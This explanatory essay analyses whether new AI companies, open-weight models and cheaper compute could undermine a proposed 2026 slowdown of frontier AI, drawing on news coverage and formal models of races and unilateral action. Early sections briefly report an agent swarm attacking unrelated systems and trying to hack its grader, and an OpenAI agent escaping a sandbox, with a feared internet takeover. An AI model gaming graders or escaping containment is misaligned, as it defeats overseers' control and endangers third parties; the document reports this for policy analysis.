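# How quickly new AI companies could emerge that ignore safety calls, and what open-weight models and cheap compute contribute

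## What the large developers asked for, and what a new company needs

In 2026 the heads of several leading artificial intelligence (AI) developers asked for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the rate at which the most capable systems improve, without stopping the training of new ones. They want to slow the frontier, the highest level of general AI capability that exists at a given date, counting only publicly available models unless stated otherwise. A handful of companies set that level, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and a voluntary slowdown binds only the companies that accept it. A new entrant, meaning a company that has not yet released a model near the frontier, could refuse to slow down and build a capable model somewhat later. What restraint among the leaders can achieve therefore depends on how much later that is, and on how much of the work the new entrant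 has to do itself.

### The calls for a slower pace

The first large public request came from 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement dated July 2026. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools that a deliberate slowdown would require, but they did not ask anyone to slow down. They reasoned that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing alone. The signatories include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI; and John Schulman of Thinking Machines, a much younger company. Schulman commented that he would like developers to start designing mechanisms for a slowdown before the government steps in.

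On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons for slowing down now. First, he wrote, AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because AI systems were doing more of the research that produces their more capable successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The second reason was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. A swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the grader that scored their work. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet.

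He proposed three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, continuing access much like an employee's, so that they can check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes what this means in practice: offices, badges and company laptops.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some forms of agreement would need government support to be legal.
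- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators, but to nothing else on the list. Amodei also set a limit on how far the whole plan could go, arguing that if companies in democracies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pass them.

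*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI developers had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI was formerly xAI, quoted the essay and wrote "Dario is right", but made no commitment. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct and said the details needed work. Only Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, promised anything concrete. In a post reproduced in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), he agreed on the need for pacing and said OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access. According to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), Altman said a few days later that he still expected rapid progress, though "slower than it otherwise could be", because monitoring a model and documenting the case for its safety both take resources.

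Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, objected to a coordinated slowdown. He wrote that every developer already has the responsibility and the incentive to train safely, and can act on its own. His example, reported in ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026), was that Meta had held back its Muse agent for several months on safety and security grounds without first asking its rivals to do the same. Later in the month, he argued that demand pushes companies to make their products safe, according to The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026). *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, as saying that AI companies should "run as fast as they can". ABC News listed President Donald Trump's opposition among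 the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown, along with competition and the profit motive.

David Sacks, who had run AI policy in Trump's White House, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily. If they did not, he wrote, their calls were a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the companies already in the lead. By mid-October, Meta's Muse models had reached the frontier. Forlini (2026), in *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier*, took this as the end of any hope of pacing the frontier, since a coordinated effort fails when one party stays out. Because Meta is an established company, the agreement lacked a major incumbent even before any newcomer could ignore it.

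### What the companies had done by December

Anthropic did part of what Sacks had demanded. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for federal legislation and described what the company had already done voluntarily. Embedded evaluators had started work. Anthropic had also delayed pretraining (the first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend) and the security of its weights (its learned numbers). ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) adds that no incident prompted the delay and that the company will extend it if safety work has not come far enough by January. Rojas (2026) points out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining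 to January* that customers lose nothing for now, because the models already on sale stay available.

InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the essay, lists further measures. Anthropic had held back some new models from public release because its misuse classifiers, which screen requests for dangerous content, fell short of its own standard. It had limited internal use of another model while testing continued. Dozens of technical staff had moved from capability teams to safety work, and the company planned to move more than 100 others.

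Anthropic had promised one measure but not yet carried it out. For the first 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Amodei called the wait an experiment and suggested that legislation require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Amodei considered six weeks a large concession. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes his reason, which is that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, got much smaller numbers when he ran the measures through the group's model of AI progress. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he estimates that the pretraining delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of two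 to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. He estimates that the 14-day wait, if Anthropic keeps to it throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. These are medians of very wide distributions, so the exact figures are unreliable. The mathematician Olle Häggström reaches a similar verdict without a model in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He compares the offer to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour.

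OpenAI had already set back its own work once. In September it paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a sandbox, an isolated test environment, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. On 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's second essay, OpenAI published a proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. Its first principle is that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and that those limits can loosen as safety methods improve. Its second is that a developer should have to show that its safeguards are sufficient before it passes each capability threshold. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit lies, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company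 that broke the rules. They also wrote that continuing to build smarter AI is imperative. Downes (2026), in a short commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, concluded that the principles amount to no limits at all. That is harsh, but a company can't comply with or violate a limit until someone names the threshold.

The White House had moved somewhat by then. According to Amodei, its Accord on Super Intelligence advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. But embedded evaluators were the only measure the developers urged between July and November that had become a shared commitment, and only two companies had publicly made that commitment.

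### How developers make a capable model

Lifland's low estimate for the six-week delay makes more sense once one knows what pretraining is and what goes on around it.

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. In pretraining, the developer shows the model trillions of fragments of text and code, called tokens, and has it predict each one from those before it. After each batch, a program adjusts the parameters to make the correct tokens slightly more probable. Developers track progress by perplexity, which OpenAI now proposes as a common measure for the industry. Log-perplexity is the average of −log *p* over a body of text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. InfoQ reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published log-perplexities in November of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5,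 about 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for later models.

Pretraining needs chips above all. Training compute is usually measured as the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A standard approximation is six times the number of parameters in use times the number of tokens, so a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁵ FLOP. Sacks, quoted by InfoQ, puts today's real frontier at about 10²⁷, a hundred times as much. If one advanced chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 3,000 chips would finish the smaller training run in a little over three months, and the larger run would need 300,000 chips to finish in the same time. At an assumed rent of two dollars per chip-hour, the smaller run would cost roughly $14 million and the larger $1.4 billion.

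This is why lawmakers use a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a law or commitment applies to a model or its developer. California and New York set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Compute is easier to measure than danger, and a small company is unlikely to cross the threshold by accident.

The other inputs are harder to price. Raw text is plentiful on the public web, but developers filter it heavily and add licensed and machine-written material. Few engineers have kept a very large cluster of chips working on one job for months. The bill above covers only the final training run, which produces the released model. Researchers first run many smaller experiments to test data mixtures and model designs. Those experiments raise algorithmic efficiency, which is the capability gained per unit of training compute. Anthropic postponed a final run but continued its research,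 so the run that starts in January can use whatever the researchers learn in the meantime, which will make up for part of the six-week delay.

A freshly pretrained model continues text. It does not reliably answer questions or consistently refuse any kind of request. Post-training is further training that teaches the model to follow instructions, reason, act as an agent or decline certain requests. In some of this training, the model learns to imitate good examples. Much of the rest is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks with a checkable result, such as making a broken program pass its tests, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Post-training can be done with far fewer chips than pretraining, although the most ambitious developers now spend heavily on it. Mainly, it needs skilled people to write the tasks and build graders that the model cannot cheat. Anthropic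 has been cleaning up its reinforcement-learning tasks to improve alignment, which suggests that even a leading developer had let faulty ones through.

Inference, or running the finished model for users, is the last stage and the only one whose cost grows with use. Each answer takes little computation, but a popular service handles an enormous number of them, and an agent may work for hours on a single request. The company also needs engineers to keep the service running and, if it chooses to guard against misuse, classifiers and staff to catch it. Inference and research compete for the same chips. Zuckerberg argued that this helps safety, because a company that commits most of its compute to serving people has less left for racing towards recursive self-improvement.

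### Three routes for a new entrant

A newcomer can train a model from scratch, going through all of these stages itself. It then needs the cluster, the data, the people, and enough money to survive a failed run, but it doesn't depend on anyone else's model. It can still use much of what earlier developers learned about architecture and data, which is in published papers or known to people it can hire.

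A new company can instead build on an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Someone else has already paid for pretraining, so the company can start at post-training with a modest number of chips and a small team. It can adapt the model to a trade or a language, or remove its tendency to refuse requests. However, the company's starting point is limited by the quality of the weights that others have chosen to publish. Compute thresholds are awkward to apply to such companies. Sacks complained that model legislation circulated by Anthropic's lobbyists set the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP and counted compute cumulatively, so that a start-up making small changes to a large open-weight model would presumably inherit the full regulatory burden.

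The third route is distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The newcomer sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, which saves much of the work of writing examples and tasks. The newcomer needs continued access to the stronger model, and the owner can close accounts that look suspicious. Distillation also does little to take the newcomer beyond what the stronger model can already do. In practice, companies mix the routes. A company may download open weights, train them on a stronger model's answers, and later pretrain its own model when it has the money.

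Stealing a model's weights would be quicker than any of these, since the thief would have a finished model. Anthropic wants its six weeks partly to improve protection against such theft.

### Three clocks

"How quickly" a new company could emerge has three meanings, and the answer can be fast for one and slow for another.

One measure of speed is the time from a company's founding to its first capable model. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and the company released its first Claude model to customers in March 2023, about two years later. By this measure, a company that starts from open weights can be much faster, because another developer has already done the pretraining.

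Another clock measures the lag between the first model to reach a capability level and a later model, usually open-weight, that matches it. A company founded last spring can have a very short first clock and still be a year behind the frontier. Measuring the lag requires a common scale, most often the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which the research group Epoch AI combines each model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. If a closed model reaches some ECI score in January and an open-weight model first reaches it in September, the lag at that level is eight months. Amodei estimated that the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to twelve months, which is a lag of this kind, though he did not tie it to the index.

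The remaining clock measures how long it takes for a fixed level of capability to come within a given budget. Cheaper chips shorten that time, and so does catch-up progress, the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a capability that someone has already reached. Suppose a model takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train today and a company can afford 10²⁵. The company would wait a little over four years if the requirement fell threefold a year, and two years if it fell tenfold.

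## The view that newcomers will undo restraint

A common response to the September proposals was that less careful companies would soon build whatever careful ones declined to build. On this view, a slowdown by some companies would change who leads AI development but have little effect on what gets built.

### Who holds the view

In *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge AI Slowdown; But Will It Happen?* (Das, 2026), Pankit Desai, who runs the cybersecurity company Sequretek, says that competition and business pressure make it impossible to stop models from improving, and that "if the US stops then maybe China will go ahead". He adds that earlier technologies needed skilled people to improve them, whereas AI now needs only money for infrastructure. If he is right, any outsider with enough money could continue where a cautious company stopped.

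China's first response gave this worry some support. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the country's commerce ministry rejected Amodei's plan within two days of his essay. But the essay had also asked Washington to cut off China's supply of advanced chips and chipmaking machines, and to close off smuggling and the use of foreign data centres over the internet as ways around the ban. Because these measures would have held Chinese developers back, the rejection is weak evidence of how the ministry would treat a more even offer. Still, *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) describes a general expectation that China would not join any voluntary slowdown. Amodei himself accepts part of the argument, since he supports a full pause only as a verifiable global freeze that includes China, according to *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one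 condition* (Betz, 2026).

The best-known American critics objected to concentrated power rather than predicting that outsiders would make a slowdown fail. Olson quotes the technology investor Gavin Baker: "I do not want a few humans in control of intelligence." Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley have objected that a slowdown arranged by the leading companies could freeze their lead. Still, an investor who objects to this has a reason to fund a challenger.

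### The argument in steps

The argument starts with the spread of knowledge through published papers and researchers who change employers. John Schulman, for instance, helped found OpenAI, then moved to Anthropic and later to Thinking Machines. Even when a model is closed, its release proves that a capability is achievable, which helps other developers judge which problems are worth funding.

Open-weight models give newcomers a trained model to build on, as well as knowledge. *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) reports that Sacks argued on a podcast in July that American companies can legally build on published weights, wherever they come from, without sending data back to China. His examples were Thinking Machines and the coding start-up Cursor, which had both trained the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.5 further on their own data. He was defending American start-ups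 against the charge that such models are tainted by intellectual property theft. The availability of these models also limits what a slowdown can do, since no agreement can recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded.

Catch-up progress then lowers the cost of matching a known capability, so more companies can afford to do it every year. An agreement therefore has to cover a growing number of companies, even if every original member complies.

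The last step in this argument is that customers and staff move to whichever company does not slow down. Hornstein reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* (The Information) that the two companies' pledges alarmed some start-ups that buy from them. This falls far short of a mass departure, and Anthropic's delay has not yet taken any model off sale. But leaving would be fairly easy. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes software firms that already buy from both Anthropic and OpenAI, which compete for their spending on price. If one fell behind, such a firm could shift its budget without finding a new supplier. Olson adds that some American companies use Chinese open-weight models to save money and protect themselves from future competition with the frontier developers. He suggests that many US businesses might revolt if the government restricted those models.

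The argument about staff is that ambitious researchers want to work where the newest models are, and that many of them own shares whose value depends on growth. In mid-September, Olson writes, observers expected Anthropic to seek a stock-market listing at a $2 trillion valuation, and global markets dipped on the first Monday after the pacing proposals. But past departures don't clearly support the argument. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they wanted more attention to safety, and Schulman signed *Pacing the Frontier* while working at a young company that could have gained from its rivals' restraint. Researchers take knowledge with them to new companies, but those companies are not always less cautious.

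If every step in this argument is correct, a company that slows down alone loses revenue and staff, and therefore influence over how others build AI. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* gave a similar reason for asking governments to help.

### The unilateralist's curse

Two theoretical papers support the view, though both predate the present dispute. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that one member's mistake can cause harm even when every member of a group wants what is best for everyone. In one of their examples, each of twenty nations could cool the planet by spraying sulphate into the air. Nineteen decide that the risks are too great, but the most optimistic nation sprays anyway and cools the planet for all twenty.

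In their model, an initiative has a true value *V*\*, which nobody knows. Each of *N* agents estimates *V*\* with its own random error and acts if the estimate is above zero. Suppose *V*\* is −1, so that acting would be a mistake, and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Each agent then has a 16% chance (*p*) of wrongly thinking the initiative worthwhile. The probability that at least one agent acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, or about 50% for four agents and 58% for five. No agent is biased, but whether anyone acts depends on the highest estimate, which tends to rise as the group grows.

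The simplest calculation about AI companies uses the same formula. Suppose each of *n* companies independently breaks a slowdown with probability *p* = 0.1. With five companies, the chance that at least one breaks it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With twenty, it is 88%. To keep the chance below 10% with twenty companies, each would need about a 99.5% chance of keeping to the slowdown. The risk also grows over time. If the five companies face the same choice afresh each year, the chance that all of them keep to the slowdown for three years is only 21%.

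These figures assume that companies decide independently, but companies influence one another. The quick succession of endorsements that Berkowitz reported in September suggests that one company's restraint makes restraint easier for the next. If twenty companies always made the same choice, the chance that any of them proceeded would stay at 10%. But one company's restraint can also make another more likely to proceed, since a company gains most from proceeding when all its rivals have stopped. In that case, the chance that at least one proceeds can be as high as *n* times *p*, which is 50% for five companies and reaches 100% at ten.

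Companies also differ in how likely they are to proceed (*p*). If four companies each have a 1% chance of proceeding and a fifth has a 90% chance, the chance that at least one proceeds is about 90%, so the company most likely to proceed matters far more than the average one. People may found a new company because they disagree with the incumbents, and its *p* would then be high from the start. Given Zuckerberg's objections, Meta's *p* must be high too.

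Bostrom and colleagues assume that everyone acts for the common good. A company that also wants profit might proceed even when it expects the result to be bad for the world, so their model understates the risk that someone will proceed. They also assume that proceeding is a mistake, which critics of pacing deny. If the true value of proceeding is positive, the lone actor benefits everyone. A forum essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, defends unilateral action in general and complains that people tend to cite the curse when they want to stop somebody else.

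The curse is not inevitable. An agent who knows about it can ask what the initiative is probably worth, given that everyone else has considered it and declined. In one example from Bostrom and colleagues, agents should act only if their estimate exceeds 0.54 when there are two of them, and 1 when there are four. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, another forum post, argues that people wrongly assume the curse affects all agents, however they reason. Groups can also agree on a common rule. American microbiologists suspended research on recombinant DNA in mid-1974, and the moratorium held until they met at Asilomar in February 1975 to agree on guidelines. National laws can set a common rule within one country, but Bostrom and colleagues warn that this may only shift the problem to the international level, because the country with the most optimistic estimate is the most likely to permit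 the work. The worry about China is an example of this problem.

One of their historical cases shows how the belief that others will proceed can end restraint. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium fission could set off a chain reaction, and resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues, which started the British bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

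### More competitors and less caution

A newcomer might do damage without taking the lead, by making the leaders less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

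Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that trims its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. But the team would have won anyway in one case out of *n*, and in those cases it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster. Teams stop trimming when the gain equals the loss:

*se*/*µ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *µ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

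When *µ* and *e* are both 1, two teams choose *s* = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, *s* falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. With ten teams, it reaches 90%.

The result depends on *µ*, which measures how much capability counts compared with cutting corners. At *µ* = 5, five teams take full precautions even at maximum enmity, because skimping gains them too little. Extra teams can also make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams gamble on low safety and a weak team seldom beats many rivals. With *e* = 0.5 and *µ* = 6, for example, the formulas give a 2.1% chance of disaster with two teams and 0.5% with five.

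When all capabilities are public, adding teams always raises the danger on average. The strongest team sets its safety at its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*, so it takes less care when the runner-up is closer. This resembles Amodei's point about the American lead over China. The formula also means that a newcomer in third place or lower has no effect. The model makes newcomers look more dangerous because it assigns every team's capability from the same range, which gives a start-up with rented chips the same chance of being strongest as Google. The model fits a race among a few comparable companies much better than the arrival of a small one.

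### Whether the company that proceeds can get there

Sacks gave the obvious reply to this view in September, when he challenged the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports him saying that their companies are the frontier, so if they don't want superintelligence, they can agree not to build it. This was too simple even then, since Google and SpaceXAI were also near the frontier, and Meta joined them within weeks. But Sacks was right that a company's refusal to join such an agreement matters only if the company can build what the others have declined to build. A start-up that trains Kimi K2.5 further may have a good product, but it has no obvious way to make something more capable than any existing model.

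To add this to the earlier calculation, let *q* be the chance that a company that proceeds reaches the capability in question during the slowdown. If companies are again independent, the chance that at least one reaches it is 1 − (1 − *pq*)^*n*. With twenty companies, *p* = 0.1 and *q* = 0.05, this is about 10%, compared with 88% under the simpler formula. If *q* rises to 0.5, it is 64%. These values are only illustrations, but *q* should rise with time, because the cost of a known capability falls and newcomers raise more money. The reply is therefore stronger for a pause of months than for one of many years.

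For newcomers to undo restraint, most of the following would have to be true:

- Some company outside the agreement has, or can soon get, the chips, money and people to reach the capability that the others are delaying.
- The cost of reaching that capability keeps falling quickly even while the leaders hold back, so followers do not depend on the leaders' discoveries or on the outputs of their newest models.
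- Developers keep publishing open weights close enough to the frontier to save a newcomer most of the work.
- Customers, staff and investors really do leave a company that slows down, and they leave soon enough to hurt it.
- The companies that gain from this take fewer precautions than the ones they overtake.
- Governments cannot, or will not, stop a company that refuses to take part.

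## The view that restraint by a few companies can hold

Other people think an agreement among today's frontier companies would gain useful time, because hardly anyone else can reach the frontier. They accept that known capabilities become cheap, but they expect newcomers to arrive late enough for the delay to be worthwhile.

### How few companies there are

In early 2025, just after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong, cheap model, Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, that "three to five companies in the US and one company in China" could build models at or near the frontier. He named Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, perhaps Meta and xAI, and DeepSeek, and thought more Chinese companies might follow. At least one, Moonshot, has since done so with Kimi K3. *America First*, an undated post about pacing, puts Chinese models only months behind after that release.

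The list is still short, which Amodei attributed in 2025 to two simultaneous trends. The cost of a given quality of model was falling roughly fourfold a year, so several companies would soon produce it cheaply. Meanwhile, the leaders were spending more and more on stronger models.

A few companies can reach an agreement more easily than many can. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, quotes the economist Samuel Hammond, who wants to coordinate "the handful of key actors" and put artificial buffers between jumps in capability so that safety research can catch up. But even with only five companies, one can easily break the agreement if each decides independently.

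Holders of this view reply that the companies' choices affect each other. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher whom Mowshowitz also quotes, argues that when one company stops, it becomes easier for others to stop. According to Sloan's *Pacing consensus* (2026), Pachocki of OpenAI hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards. Amodei relied more on law when he told ChinaTalk that a single statute can bind every Western developer, so each knows that its rivals are following the same rules. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is likewise more hopeful about domestic regulation than about international restraint, though fairly pessimistic about both.

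In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a handful of companies set the pace but doesn't want them to police themselves. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race it proposes to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. This is a reason to prefer a law to a private agreement, but it doesn't show that restraint by so few companies would fail.

### Pacing without losing the lead

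Amodei makes his strongest claim about China in his September essay, where he wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

Parrack (2026) defends a similar position in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought. He argues that having about nine times China's AI compute is a more important advantage for the US than being a few months ahead in research. As AI systems take over more of the research, a country with more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments at once, so it could slow down for a while and still be able to speed up again. In a policy paper on competition with China, Anthropic also calls compute the most important ingredient in frontier models.

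Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute while the US does not. No single American company has the country's ninefold advantage in compute. If five companies shared the nine units equally, each would have 1.8 units to China's one.

What counts as a lead is also unclear. Bauschard (2026) notes in *The Race to What?* that one country could have the best model while the other has AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. He argues that a lead matters only when it changes what one side can do to the other. A country could therefore keep its lead on benchmarks through a slowdown and still gain little security from it, or lose that lead without much harm.

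### How leaders stay ahead while costs fall

The theory behind this view is clearest in a paper by Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. They treat a model's performance *p* as the result of two conversions:

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

Here *i* is the money a developer spends on training compute. The function *f*ₕ turns money into operations, and improves as chips become cheaper. The function *f*ₐ turns operations into performance, and improves as algorithms get better. Together, these improvements cut the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled pictures, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

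Any such gain makes a given level of performance cheaper, so more developers can reach it (the access effect). It also lets a given budget buy more performance, so the developers with the largest budgets move further ahead in absolute terms (the performance effect).

A small example shows both effects. Suppose efficiency improves fourfold a year, and training budgets stay fixed at $1.6 billion for a leader, $100 million for a follower and $6.25 million for a small laboratory. The leader can only just achieve capability X today. The table gives each developer's effective compute (budget multiplied by efficiency) as a multiple of what X requires.

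| Year | Cost of X | Leader | Follower | Small laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.6 billion | 1 | 1/16 | 1/256 |
| 2 | $100 million | 16 | 1 | 1/16 |
| 4 | $6.25 million | 256 | 16 | 1 |

The access effect is the falling cost of X, and the performance effect is the rise in the numbers in each developer's column. The follower gets X after two years and the small laboratory after four, but the leader always has 16 times the follower's effective compute. In general, the lag in years is log *R* / log *g*, where *R* is the leader's budget divided by the follower's and *g* is the factor by which efficiency improves each year. A follower that raises four times as much money gets X a year sooner.

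Pilz and colleagues then relax their assumptions. Leaders have increased their spending faster than anyone else, which lengthens the lag. If the leader in the example doubled its budget every year, the follower would need three years to match what the leader had in year 2. Leaders also keep their discoveries to themselves. OpenAI published the design of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023. But a leader that publishes its weights gives everyone the capability at once, and a thief who stole the weights could give it to a rival.

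Pilz and colleagues show that leaders lose their advantage when performance reaches a ceiling, because the access effect continues after the performance effect has stopped. An agreed limit on capability acts as such a ceiling. In the example, if the leader stayed at X, the follower would catch up in two years. If the leader's effective compute doubled each year instead of quadrupling, the follower would need four years. The paper similarly concludes, without giving numbers, that a collective pause is likely to work only while few developers can reach the capability in question.

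These figures assume that efficiency improves just as fast when the leaders hold back. *America First* speculates that it would improve more slowly, because Chinese developers draw on American models, so American restraint alone might slow everyone. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) think the gap between Chinese and American models during a slowdown matters more than the gap today.

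### A lead as time to prepare

If the developers with the largest budgets reach new capabilities first, they should usually reach dangerous ones first too. Pilz and colleagues infer that these leaders can use the time before others catch up to prepare. A leader could use its best model to find flaws in widely used software, so that engineers can fix them before weaker models can exploit them. It could also warn governments about what is coming. Even when other developers' models are nearly as good, a leader with more chips can run many more copies of its own model for defence.

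The interval is useful only if the leader knows it has begun. Without rigorous testing, a developer may discover a dangerous capability only after a model is in general use. Companies may also have little commercial reason to build defences, so Pilz and colleagues suggest governments may have to pay for them.

Leaders can also use their lead to delay the capability itself, but that leaves them less time to prepare defences. In 2025 Amodei suggested to ChinaTalk that a country two years ahead might spend six months making its own systems safe, which would leave it 18 months ahead. By September 2026 he put the American lead at six to twelve months at most. Spending the same share of that lead, a quarter, would allow a delay of about six to thirteen weeks. Anthropic's six-week delay is at the bottom of that range.

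But Amodei also wrote that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. That is as long as his highest estimate of the lead, and possibly four times as long as his lowest. The extra time would have to come from chip controls that hold China back or from China agreeing to slow down too. Lifland thinks even two years would be too short, and that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, and so probably an international deal. Mowshowitz (2026), however, agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the American advantage is large enough for reasonable precautions.

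The two ways of finding more time, cooperating with China and widening the American lead, may conflict. The technology commentator Xiang Ligang, quoted by Stan, complained that Amodei accepts the need for Chinese cooperation while asking for restrictions meant to widen that lead. Bauschard adds that if the lead became overwhelming, China's leaders could see their chance to act disappearing, which would give them a reason to act while they still can.

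### When being ahead does not protect anyone

The case for preparing is strongest where harm depends on how capable a model is relative to others. In financial trading, a follower gains little from its model if competitors have one 16 times stronger. Cyber defence is partly similar, because the side with the better model can find flaws first, but someone still has to install the fixes.

Other harms depend on a model's absolute capability. If X is enough to help someone design a dangerous pathogen, the follower's model is as dangerous in year 2 as the leader's was in year 0, however far the leader has advanced since. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a toxic agent designed with one protein model, for which a somewhat stronger model cannot easily find a cure. A model that nobody can control poses a similar problem, because a better model elsewhere may be unable to contain it and may itself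 be hard to control.

The risk of such harms depends on how many developers have passed the threshold, since any one of them could cause the disaster. The performance effect does not lower that number.

The interval before a follower catches up still has some value, because some defences work no matter who is ahead. Companies that make DNA to order can screen their orders, and governments can restrict laboratory equipment. But these defences have to be ready before the interval ends, so a restraint agreement that lasts two years helps a great deal if screening takes one year to introduce, and much less if it takes five.

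The leading companies may also not always be the first to develop a dangerous capability. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, needed only about 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. An agreement among the companies with the largest clusters would not affect a specialised biological model of that size. Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in large general-purpose models, but they allow for exceptions.

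### The race to the top

An agreement would be easier to keep if caution also helped a company compete. Amodei has long argued that it can, and calls the process a race to the top. In his fullest account, from November, he says that some candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice it has adopted, and that he asks them to explain their choice to the employers they turned down. After a few such conversations, he writes, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect, and rivals can adopt safety methods that Anthropic publishes.

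The threat of regulation adds to the pressure. He told ChinaTalk that when one company behaves much more responsibly than the rest, regulators have more reason to go after the others.

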